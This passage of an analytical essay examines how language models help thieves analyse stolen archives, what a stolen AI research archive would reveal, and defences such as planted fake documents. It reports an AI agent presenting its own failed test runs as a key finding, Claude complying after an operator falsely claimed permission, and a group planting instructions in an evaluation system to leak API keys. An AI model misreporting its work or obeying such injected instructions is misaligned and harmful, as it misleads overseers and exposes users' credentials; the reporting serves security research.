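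The parties dispute parts of this story. OpenAI said that its tools had refused the hacker's requests, as Dataconomy reported, and Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. In favour of Gambit's account, its researchers recovered material from servers the attacker controlled, as Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* explains. OpenAI's tools may also have refused some requests and not others. In the ransomware case, for example, Claude refused to continue at one organisation, but complied in a new session after the operator claimed to have permission.

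Other hackers have used models to gather files without analysing them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malicious software that the Russian government-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. The software prompted Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight Chinese model, for commands to copy office documents, PDFs and text files from a user's folders. The model never received the documents, so it could not identify the valuable ones. A second program used AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for passwords and other login secrets. This program did select what to steal, but login secrets are useful mainly for getting into more systems.

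### Old thefts in a new search engine

In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14 of them. The activist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including lists of party members and donors, and with Claude's help built a search engine that combined the new material with data from older breaches by other people. It held tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and information from justice systems. The activist published it on the dark web, where anyone could look up people associated with a particular political movement by name.

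Combining data in this way can make an old theft more harmful. For example, an old file might link phone numbers to home addresses, and a newly stolen list might link phone numbers to political donations. Together they reveal where a party's donors live, which neither does alone. Combining them requires treating "06 12 34 56 78" and "+33 6 12 34 56 78" as the same French number, and the activist's program included a step for converting phone and identity numbers to a standard form.

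Claude's main contribution here was writing software. Ordinary database programs have been able to match records for decades, but building a system of this size used to take a team of programmers. Another French-speaking hacker in the Anthropic report built a similar service with data from several French breaches, including one with about 400,000 records from a telecoms company.

Technical archives are harder to combine because alloys have no equivalent of a phone number, and the engine maker and the foundry might use different names for the same one. A language model may be able to match the names using the alloy's composition and melting point. An ordinary database program could do this only if someone had already organised those figures. A report from the engine maker that is useless on its own becomes much easier to understand if the foundry's files contain the drawing it refers to. Each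 new archive can also be compared with every earlier one, so adding an eleventh archive to ten increases the number of possible pairs from 45 to 55.

Thieves who kept their old files can also go through them again with a language model. The Chinese army unit in Mandiant's report took roughly 310 million pages from one organisation. At 300 words a page, that would be about 124 billion tokens, which DeepSeek's model could process for about $19,000. Nobody outside the unit knows whether it still has the files, and much of the information will have lost its value by now. But the price is low enough that an intelligence service could justify trying it even if it expected to find little.

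### Secrets pieced together from several documents

A model might also help someone infer information that none of the available documents contains. In *AI and Declassification* (2024), Adam Klein, a former chair of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, applied this argument to the American government, which often releases secret documents with the sensitive passages blacked out. He pointed out that language models predict text from its context, which is also how someone would guess the words under a black box. The length of the box provides another clue.

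The argument is stronger if a rival has stolen some of the originals. The rival could compare a stolen original with the version the government released to learn what officials tend to remove and how they write about it. It could then train a model on such pairs and apply it to documents it has only in their public version. Klein thought China and Russia already had plenty of material, possibly including the 1.5 million documents that former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden took.

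People have always made such guesses, but few analysts know American intelligence well enough to make good ones, and those few have other work to do. A model could go through far more documents. Klein accepted that most of its guesses might be wrong, but argued that people could discard the bad ones and that a few correct ones would justify the effort.

How useful a model's guesses are depends on how easily people can recognise the correct ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 guesses and 20 are right. If an analyst can check each guess in an hour, finding each secret takes an average of 50 hours, and a government would gladly accept that much work. If the analyst has no way to check, 98 per cent of the guesses are wrong and nobody can tell which.

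Anthropic later found a case that resembles the possibility Klein described, although the material was public. A user in China, who claimed to lead a team of three writing about defence intelligence, asked Claude about American directed-energy weapons, including a microwave weapon for use against drone swarms. The microwave weapon's existence had become public only days earlier. The user wanted to identify the device that generates the microwaves and its supplier. The team searched more than a dozen databases, traced the ownership of possible suppliers and adjusted the probability of each candidate as it learned more.

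The turbine blade example shows how this adjustment works. Suppose a rival wants to know which of three companies coats the blades, and starts with the probabilities in the second column. It then finds a company newsletter mentioning that the engine maker's staff often travel to a certain town. Company B has its main factory there, C has a small office and A has nothing. For each company, the rival estimates how likely the newsletter would be to mention such trips if that company were the supplier, and multiplies this by the company's starting probability. It then divides each result by the sum of all three so that the new probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

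| Company | Starting probability | Chance of the clue if this company is the supplier | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 17% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 0.18 | 62% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 0.06 | 21% |

A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability for B to 82 per cent. A clue from a website that had copied the newsletter should not change the estimate, and a model that counted such copies as new evidence would become overconfident. Anthropic did not disclose whether the Chinese team identified the right supplier.

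### How much an AI company can see

Mandiant could not learn who read the files that the Chinese army unit stole. An AI company can now sometimes watch a thief process stolen files, but it sees only what the thief sends to its own models, as Anthropic acknowledged in its account of the Chinese campaign.

Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and in 2026 it wrote that its examples "aren't typical misuse". Its own statistics give some idea of how unusual they are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common purpose of the 13,873 recorded actions was to avoid detection. Only 2.8 per cent, or about 390, were for getting data out of a victim's network.

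Even this figure doesn't measure the analysis of stolen documents, because Guru and colleagues classified the actions with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods. The catalogue covers an attack up to the point where the hackers remove data or cause damage, so it has no category for an engineer who later asks a model to explain a stolen drawing. They also included only accounts whose activity Anthropic could describe in enough detail, so the sample may not represent all the hackers who use Claude.

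Commercial interests may affect which stories reach the public. Microsoft, Check Point and Gambit all sell security products or services, and Anthropic benefits if people think its models are powerful. But Anthropic also disclosed, against its commercial interest, that its safeguards had failed in several cases, and it has firm evidence of what the owners of the accounts it banned had asked for.

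The evidence that language models helped hackers get results is much weaker than the evidence that hackers used them. For example, a Chinese group used Google's Gemini model to compile information on people in Pakistan. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google did not see the group attack anyone as a direct result, but that the group soon targeted similar people in Pakistan. The research probably helped, though the group might have chosen those targets anyway. It would be even harder to link a stolen drone design to a new drone, because the drone might take years to appear and its makers would not name their sources.

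AI companies can't see what hackers do with open-weight models on their own computers. An intelligence service with a valuable archive has good reason to work this way, so the public cases come disproportionately from people willing to send stolen data to someone else's computers. GTG-20006 did so despite its apparent links to the Russian state. It may have found Claude better or more convenient than any model it could run itself, an advantage that will shrink as open-weight models improve.

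Some hackers already use commercial models alongside private ones. A Chinese military researcher whom Anthropic banned had been using Claude alongside a private model on an internal network. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, which used private models to write reports on the owners of phone numbers. The system kept running after Anthropic closed the consultant's account.

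Using a Chinese provider does not guarantee privacy either. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, one of those requests contained surveillance footage from a user who was probably connected to the Chinese army and presumably did not intend to share it with an American company.

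## What could be learned from a stolen AI research archive?

An AI company's research archive records how it makes its models, so a stolen copy could help a rival build the next one. The archive would not let a thief run an existing model unless it included the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. People who worry about theft from AI companies usually think first of the weights, which anyone with enough computers can use to run the model.

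The most valuable contents of a stolen AI research archive are algorithmic secrets, unpublished methods that let a developer get more capability from the same computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how to measure the effect of such methods. A method that halves the computing needed to train an equally capable model has a compute efficiency gain of two. The article's examples are rotary embeddings, which encode the position of each word in a text, and filtering the training data. Both are public, but leading companies now keep many of their improvements secret.

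### Code, logs and arguments

Training code is the program that turns text into a model, and configuration files set the details of each run, such as the size of the model and the mix of data. Programmers also keep earlier versions of their code, usually with a date, an author and a short note explaining each change. These records make drafts much easier to put in order than those in an engine maker's archive.

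Each training run leaves a log of measurements. In pretraining, the first stage, the main measurement is the loss, which is how badly the model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Many of the logs come from failed experiments, which companies seldom publish. A rival that has these logs can avoid paying to test the same ideas.

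Design documents describe what a team intended to do. Internal messages are less orderly, but they contain the hunches, complaints and arguments that people leave out of formal reports.

AI agents now also write some of the records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves, and proposes measuring how well people oversee the agents involved. Overseers need a record of what the agents did, and agents need written notes to carry work from one session to the next, whereas a human researcher can remember it. As agents do more of the research, the archive should therefore grow and less of the knowledge should stay in people's heads. But the agents' reports will include mistakes like the one GPT-6 Astra made when it presented its own failed test runs as a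 key finding about other models.

A recent outside review gives some idea of how much companies value this material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, which evaluates AI models, could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

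OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in November and acknowledged that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A rival can learn from such figures how well OpenAI's models predict text, but not how OpenAI made them so good at it.

### Which of 400 changes did the company keep?

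In this invented example, an AI company tested 400 changes to its training method before starting a large run. A rival has the archive and wants to know which changes the company kept, and why.

The files list different sets of changes. The researchers' database of experiments marks 60 changes as successful, while the planning document for the large run lists 35. The configuration file used to start the run switches on 30 changes, and only 27 of these are in the plan.

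The configuration file is better evidence than the plan because it controlled the training run, but it is incomplete. An agent could learn from the code's history that programmers had already built in five more changes permanently, so these needed no switch and nobody listed them in the plan. It could learn from the log that engineers turned off two of the 30 changes after a week because training had become unstable. The company therefore kept 33 changes to the end (30 + 5 − 2).

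A model that ran a single search and relied on the planning document would have included eight changes that never entered the run. It would also have missed the five changes built into the program and the three that engineers added after writing the plan.

The reasons for the changes are harder to establish. For 21 of the 33 changes, the archive has a sound comparison between a run with the change and a run without it. For seven, the only explanation is in a message or an agent's report, and for the other five there is no explanation in any file.

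Change 212 is one of the seven. An agent reported that it saved 4 per cent of the computing, but the logs show that the run with the change also used newer training data, so either could have caused the saving. Two weeks later a researcher wrote to a colleague that the team was keeping 212 because it made training steadier, which is probably why the company kept it. To learn whether it also saves computing, the rival would have to repeat the comparison with the same data in both runs.

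Some of the rejected changes may be useful too. Change 87 reduced computing by 3 per cent in tests, but the company dropped it because, according to the messages, its chips spent so long waiting for data that the run took longer overall. A rival with different chips might want the change. Change 305 is listed in the database as a failure, but a programmer found a bug in it the next day and nobody tested it again, so reading the archive can't reveal whether it works.

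Luck also affects the results. Suppose that 360 of the 400 changes do nothing, and that a useless change has a 5 per cent chance of looking helpful in a test. About 18 useless changes will look like successes, which is nearly a third of the 60 in the database. Someone who saw only the 60 successes could not estimate this number. With the whole archive, an agent can count how many changes the company tried, check which results researchers reproduced, and trust the rest less.

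Even if all 33 results were reliable, the rival would not know from them what the changes do together. If each change cuts the computing needed by 3 per cent and their effects are independent, the company needs 0.97³³, or about 37 per cent, of the original amount, a 2.7-fold gain. But two changes may fix the same problem, in which case the second adds nothing. There are 528 pairs among 33 changes, and no company would test them all. The rival could adopt the whole set and hope that it works as well on its own model.

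### Why this archive suits a machine

An AI archive avoids many of the difficulties of turbine engineers' papers. Most of it began as digital text or code, so it contains few scanned tables or drawings with tiny symbols for a model to misread. Models' training data also covers the field well, because researchers have published a huge amount of work on training language models, along with much of the code, while much less is public about casting single-crystal turbine blades.

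The application stage can also be quicker. Testing a new alloy requires a furnace, a mould and a test rig, but testing a training change may require only editing a few lines of code and starting a small run. An agent can edit the code and start the run, so an agent that reads about change 212 can repeat the flawed comparison itself without waiting for laboratory time.

The archive would also supply ideas that agents struggle to produce. Owen and Bye's agents did badly when they had to invent a training method. With a stolen description of one, they would only have had to reproduce it, which is usually easier.

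A less obvious benefit is that the thief obtains the results of experiments it could not have afforded. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument is that researchers without computing power cannot find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

labour⁰·⁵⁵ × computing⁰·⁴⁵

where "computing" is the computing power available for research. A company with as much research labour as its rival but a tenth of the computing would progress at 0.1⁰·⁴⁵, or about 35 per cent, of its rival's speed. It would need between six and seven times as much labour to keep up. The exponents are a modelling choice, but the general point is plausible, and it makes records of expensive experiments especially valuable to a developer that is short of chips.

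### What the thief would still lack

The same shortage of chips makes it harder to use what the records contain, because some results hold only at a certain scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the switch from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to Transformers, the design behind today's models. In training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer was about 6 times as compute-efficient. At 10¹⁷ operations it was 28 times as efficient, and the researchers extrapolated a 91-fold gain at the scale at which Transformers first appeared in 2017. A thief with only enough chips for the smallest test would have greatly underestimated the gain at larger scales.

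A small test can also mislead in the other direction, when a change helps small models but not large ones, so developers repeat promising tests at larger scales. Suppose the final run in the example takes 10²⁶ operations, and a trustworthy test takes a hundredth of that. Testing all 400 changes would take four times as much computing as the final run. If the rival tested only the 12 kept changes that have no sound comparison on file, it would need 12 per cent as much. Good analysis of the archive can therefore save a great deal of computing, but a company that struggles to afford one large run may still find the remaining tests expensive.

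Code from a large company often fails to run elsewhere. It may call internal services that the thief did not copy, or require chips that only the company has. An agent can rewrite much of it, but the new version may behave slightly differently. If a test then fails, it could be because the method doesn't work or because the rewrite introduced an error.

Missing training data can be a bigger gap. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Most of the improvement must have come from later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. This requires many tasks and reliable ways of grading the answers. An archive could explain how the company used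 the tasks without containing them, much as the blade report referred to a drawing that the thief did not have.

Finally, someone had to decide which 33 changes to combine and when a strange measurement was worth investigating. Some of these decisions will appear in messages, but others come from experience that researchers never put into words, as with the laser builders' short leads. METR's review suggests that even good access leaves ambiguity. METR found several plausible interpretations for much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, even though they could ask each other questions. A thief could not question the people who wrote the files.

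These gaps matter most to a small company or a criminal group. A rival developer with its own chips, data and experienced staff would have most of what it needed, and might learn a lot from one sentence about why a run failed.

### How fast the secrets lose value

The Americans who catalogued German aeronautical research after 1945 kept papers up to fourteen years old. AI training methods go out of date much sooner, because other developers find the same improvements or better ones.

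Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast methods improve. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, *C*, and related it to the computing used in training, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with more computing (*F*), and *b* is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained the models in each generation in the same way. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. For capability to stay the same, ln *F* must therefore fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, a year. This means a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth (*e*⁻¹·⁷⁷) of the computing.

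This sixfold gain is very uncertain, mainly because the value of *k* is uncertain. The three Llama generations give gains of fourfold, fivefold and 20-fold, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate was ninefold. They also assumed that the gain is the same at every scale, which the Transformer results contradict.

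MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model falls, which is close to what a thief trying to catch up would care about. One reader objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency. The article also cites an older estimate of threefold a year for pretraining from 2012 to 2023.

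Suppose an archive contains everything that its owner knows and its rivals do not, and that the rivals would match it in six months. If methods improve *g*-fold a year and the thief takes *t* months to put the archive to use, the thief's advantage over those rivals is

advantage = *g*^((6 − *t*)/12)

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a six-month lead would let a thief who used the archive at once do as much with one unit of computing as others could with 6^0.5, or about 2.4. After three months of analysis the advantage would fall to 6^0.25, or about 1.6, and after six months it would be gone.

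| Yearly gain | Used at once | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 1.3 | none |
| 6-fold | 2.4 | 1.6 | none |
| 9-fold | 3.0 | 1.7 | none |
| 16-fold | 4.0 | 2.0 | none |
| 60-fold | 7.7 | 2.8 | none |

Assuming a sixfold yearly gain, a thief with $100 million to spend on computing who used the archive at once would in effect have about $245 million. Waiting three months would reduce that to $157 million. Waiting 124 days, the Stasi's average wait for a rating, would reduce it to about $130 million.

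The calculation assumes that progress is smooth, although discoveries come in jumps. It also assumes that the thief's own methods are as good as the rivals', that the thief obtains the full six months of progress instead of one or two useful tricks, and that the stolen methods work equally well with the thief's chips and data. A developer that would have needed a year to catch up would gain more, starting with a sixfold advantage and keeping a 3.8-fold one after three months. Someone who learned only about change 87 would gain 3 per cent at best.

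It also leaves out testing. Suppose human analysts need three months to analyse the archive, a model needs one week, and the rival then spends two months on test runs in either case. The advantage would be about 1.2 with human analysts and 1.8 with the model. Faster reading helps a lot in this example, but the test runs still use up two months of the six-month lead.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, which suggests that stolen research could be valuable. According to Radar Digital, he credited this progress with allowing Anthropic to train most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But he described computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a thief with little of it would remain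 at a disadvantage even with perfect knowledge of the methods.

### What thieves have taken so far

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was committed by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, its specialised network cards and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They covered the machines that train models more than the training methods.

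Ding meanwhile discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company in China. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* adds that he claimed to be one of only ten people in the world who could replicate it. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

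In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

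The public record does not show that anyone built anything from the documents. Courthouse News reported that Ding argued before the trial that he had never managed to disclose the secrets. The judge did not accept that the espionage charge required disclosure, so the prosecutors did not have to prove that Ding had disclosed anything. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

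In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company, on the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three entities connected with MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the government accused them of taking part in or supporting the theft. The accusation does not establish that Ding's company had a working supercomputer or had begun to build one.

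The new company would have needed money, staff, and chips to connect, not more readers. Ding was an engineer who knew Google's systems. A language model could also read the documents, since 2,000 pages at 300 words a page come to about 800,000 tokens, which fit into a single large context window and would cost about $6 to read with Claude Fable 5.2.

An earlier theft from OpenAI involved the kind of informal discussion that can explain why a company made a decision. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from an online forum for employees. The hacker did not reach the systems in which OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. There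 is no public evidence that anyone used the information.

In March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. A file in a routine software release allowed anyone to recover about half a million lines. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. Outside developers quickly copied the code, found references to unreleased features, and used AI tools to help analyse it and rewrite it in other programming languages.

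If a line averages ten tokens, the code is five million tokens long and would cost about $40 to read with Claude Fable 5.2. The leak is good evidence that AI can help outsiders understand and reproduce a large program within days, but weak evidence about research archives. This is because Claude Code is the software around a model, the leak did not include the model's weights or the records of how Anthropic trained them, and the developers could test their copies immediately on ordinary computers.

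### Thirty AI companies in four days

Criminals have also begun to look for ways into AI companies. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 demanded up to $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of stolen data. The group had mostly attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies before it turned to the AI industry.

The group first planted malicious instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. The instructions made the system disclose the credentials it held, including API keys from several AI providers. An API key is a code that lets a program use a provider's models at the key owner's expense. The group then used the vendor's keys to run its own attacks. In a follow-up campaign, it tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

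The group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic reported that the stolen keys belonged to its customers and that the group never broke into Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic's account of the campaign describes no theft of research files, so the group was trying to use the model rather than learn how to make one.

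A thief may find some of an AI company's secrets at a smaller organisation with fewer people to guard them. Vendors and outside evaluators sometimes work with unreleased models or see confidential evidence about them, as METR did at Anthropic.

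## Can owners make a stolen archive harder to analyse?

In the early 1980s the CIA began to supply false designs and faulty equipment to the Soviet programme that collected Western technology. It knew what to offer from 4,000 documents that Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated stolen material for the KGB, photographed for French intelligence under the code name Farewell. The documents showed what Soviet collectors had obtained and what they still wanted. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about them in July 1981, and they later provided much of the public data on the programme.

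In January 1982 Gus Weiss, a National Security Council staff member, suggested to CIA director William Casey that the agency fill some of these orders itself. The items would seem genuine on arrival but fail later, according to Weiss's article *The Farewell Dossier*, which the CIA published. Doctored computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information on stealth aircraft and space defence.

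Weiss knew the operation from the inside, but he was judging his own idea and gives no figures for the damage. The Western allies also used Vetrov's documents to expel or expose about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss credits this with the collapse of the KGB's technology collection in Europe, so it is hard to tell how much the false material contributed.

Weiss's article does not mention the operation's most famous supposed result. The Moscow Times article *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported that Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary, wrote in a 2004 memoir that sabotaged software had caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline. The National Security Archive, an American group that collects declassified records, retold the story in Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), but had found no government documents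 to support it.

Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the region, blamed faulty construction for an explosion there in April 1982. He told The Moscow Times (*KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*) that he knew of no other gas explosion there that year. Pchelintsev had a motive to deny a CIA success, but the dates support him. Weiss took his idea to Casey only in January, which left three months for the KGB to steal the software, engineers to install it and the fault to appear. A participant supports the account of the flawed turbines, but the evidence that the CIA caused an explosion comes largely from Reed's memoir.

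Weiss believed the plan would succeed even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything they had collected. An undetected false document can lead a thief's engineers to build something that fails, and a detected one makes them suspect the genuine documents too and have to check them all. Weiss writes that the Soviets never detected the operation, so the case is evidence only of the harm from undetected documents.

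The CIA also knew from Vetrov's list which fakes the Soviets would accept, an advantage that most companies lack. A company worried about a hacker copying its whole archive can't know which documents the hacker's customers want, so it has to plant fakes throughout it.

### Twelve fakes for every real document

A group around the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian built a system that automatically writes many false versions of each technical document (Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues, *FORGE*, 2019). The system maps the concepts in the original, selects important ones and replaces them with related concepts. A panel of 20 people found the false versions highly believable.

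FORGE takes its replacements from an ontology, a structured dictionary of the concepts in a field. Few specialised fields have one, and writing one is expensive. *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft* (Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses word embeddings instead. Its system, WE-FORGE, groups nouns with similar embeddings and replaces a noun with another from the same group. It does not replace the most important terms, because changing them is more likely to expose the fake.

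The test used 20 patents. Readers received 13 versions of each, one of them genuine, and picked the three they thought most likely to be the original. The table includes percentages calculated from the published results.

| Readers and patents | Original picked first | Original among the three picks |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, computer science | 23% | 44% |
| Graduate students, computer science | 31% | 52% |
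| Crowd workers, chemistry | 12% | 34% |
| Guessing | 8% | 23% |

The fakes worked, but the graduate students' first picks were correct four times as often as chance would predict. The students spent about 20 minutes on each set, or 90 seconds per version. An engineer deciding whether to spend a month casting a blade would take longer and could compare the report with other files.

Even readers as good as the students would waste a lot of laboratory time. If a laboratory can test 50 documents a month and tests the first pick from each of 50 sets, it would test about 16 genuine documents instead of 50. With random picks, it would test about four.

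This defence requires extra storage and takes up authors' time. Every document has twelve false copies, and WE-FORGE relies on each document's author to review the replacements. If that takes five minutes per fake, protecting 1,000 documents takes 1,000 hours. Each version also contains an authentication code, so an employee with the right key can identify the real one. An employee who doesn't check the code could still follow a fake and cast a blade at the wrong temperature.

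Careless fakes can reveal the original. For example, the owner of a ten-step casting process might make one fake by deleting a step and another by adding one. A thief who has all three versions and knows that each fake differs from the original by one step can work out that the ten-step version is genuine, because the other two differ from each other by two steps.

Kang, Molinaro and colleagues describe this problem and a method that avoids it in *Randomized Generation of Adversary-Aware Fake Knowledge Graphs to Combat Intellectual Property Theft* (2021). Their program chooses a set of versions that it would have been equally likely to choose if any other member had been the original, so knowing how the program works doesn't help a thief identify the original. Ten people with advanced degrees in computer engineering looked at small graphs, each mixed with nine fakes, and picked a fake first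 86.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 90 per cent expected from guessing.

Fakes that differed only slightly from the original fooled these readers most often, but a fake with one small change may still reveal nearly everything to a rival.

Another weakness of swapping nouns is that the new word may contradict the surrounding text. Kang and colleagues give the example of replacing "iron" with "zinc" in a sentence about metal powder. If the next paragraph describes heating the powder to 1,100 degrees, a metallurgist will know that zinc melts well below that temperature. *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception* (2022) criticises WE-FORGE for ignoring context in this way and has a language model choose the replacements. *A Psycholinguistics-Inspired Method to Counter IP Theft using Fake Documents*, by Denisenko, Zhang and colleagues, takes account of how surprising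 each word would be to a reader.

An AI company would need to fake other kinds of file, such as code and training logs. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) describes programs that generate fake internal wiki pages and whole software repositories. The fake code is meant to look real in a search engine or a file viewer, but an agent that can run it may still detect that it is fake. A fake log of a large training run would be harder to expose, because the thief might have to repeat the run to check it.

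### False entries in a stolen graph

Some companies have already turned their documents into a knowledge graph, a map of people, components and projects like the one described earlier. A thief who copies the graph can skip much of the analysis. Wang, Lv and colleagues propose filling such a graph with false entries that only the owner's software can remove (*Making Theft Useless*, 2026).

The AURA system looks for the smallest set of points that touches every line in the graph, so that false entries around those points can affect every relationship. A language model generates false points, and a second program generates plausible false lines. AURA then tests these candidates and keeps those that change a model's answers most. If the graph correctly records that Brandt tested alloy K417, AURA might add that Brandt tested K471.

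Every entry, true or false, has an encrypted tag. The owner's software decrypts the tags and discards the false entries before the language model receives anything. A thief without the key sees the tags only as meaningless characters.

Wang and colleagues tested AURA with four language models on four public collections of facts. With the doctored graph, the models gave wrong answers to about 95 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly from the clean one. With Microsoft's GraphRAG software, the figure was about 92 per cent.

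These figures understate how useful the stolen graph still was. In one collection, 57 per cent of the wrong answers contained the correct fact alongside a false one, 25 per cent were entirely wrong, and in 19 per cent the model declined to answer. An engineer who receives two possible alloys can test both, which is slower than having one right answer but much better than having none.

The false entries were hard to remove. Two standard programs for finding anomalies in graphs together found 5.5 per cent of them. The researchers trained a third program on the clean graph, which a real thief would not have. It removed 20 per cent of the false entries, but the model still gave wrong answers to 82 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

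Wang and colleagues did not test whether a language model could remove the false entries from the graph. A model would easily reject one of them, that Martin Scorsese directed *Titanic*, but it would not have the knowledge to reject false entries about a company's unpublished alloys. Wang and colleagues argue that a thief with enough experts to clean the graph could have built it without stealing. This is doubtful for a rival engine maker, which may employ excellent metallurgists and still lack another company's test results.

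Honest users got the same answers as they did from the clean graph, and their queries took between 1 and 14 per cent longer. But the graph can become much larger. In the collection about films, AURA added 252,145 false entries to 134,741 real ones. The protection also fails if the thief steals the key. It covers only the graph, so someone who copies the original reports can have a language model build a clean graph from them.

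### Can a model find the fakes?

A model that can compare thousands of files might detect that one report contradicts the rest. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research in which human readers struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting statements were far apart.

Models have quickly become better at recognising contradictions in simple cases. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on short lists of contradictory statements about where objects were. GPT-4o recognised the contradiction in 15 per cent of cases, while o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, recognised it in 99 per cent. These models were given all the statements together, but in a large archive a model first has to find the two pages that contradict each other.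 *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this task as largely unexplored.

Contradictions arise in Wikipedia without anyone planting fakes. They also arise in company archives, where a final report may correct a figure in a draft. A model that treats every contradiction as evidence of a fake would discard genuine drafts. It might also discard the most valuable report in the archive, because a secret result that contradicts the published research looks like a fake.

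Cross-checking also fails if the fakes agree with one another. *FORGE* (2026), which is unrelated to Subrahmanian's system, describes a set of false documents that supported one another's claims about nuclear fusion. In a case study, these documents accounted for 86 per cent of what an AI research agent retrieved, and the agent's report repeated their claims. Adding a checking step reduced the share to 38 per cent.

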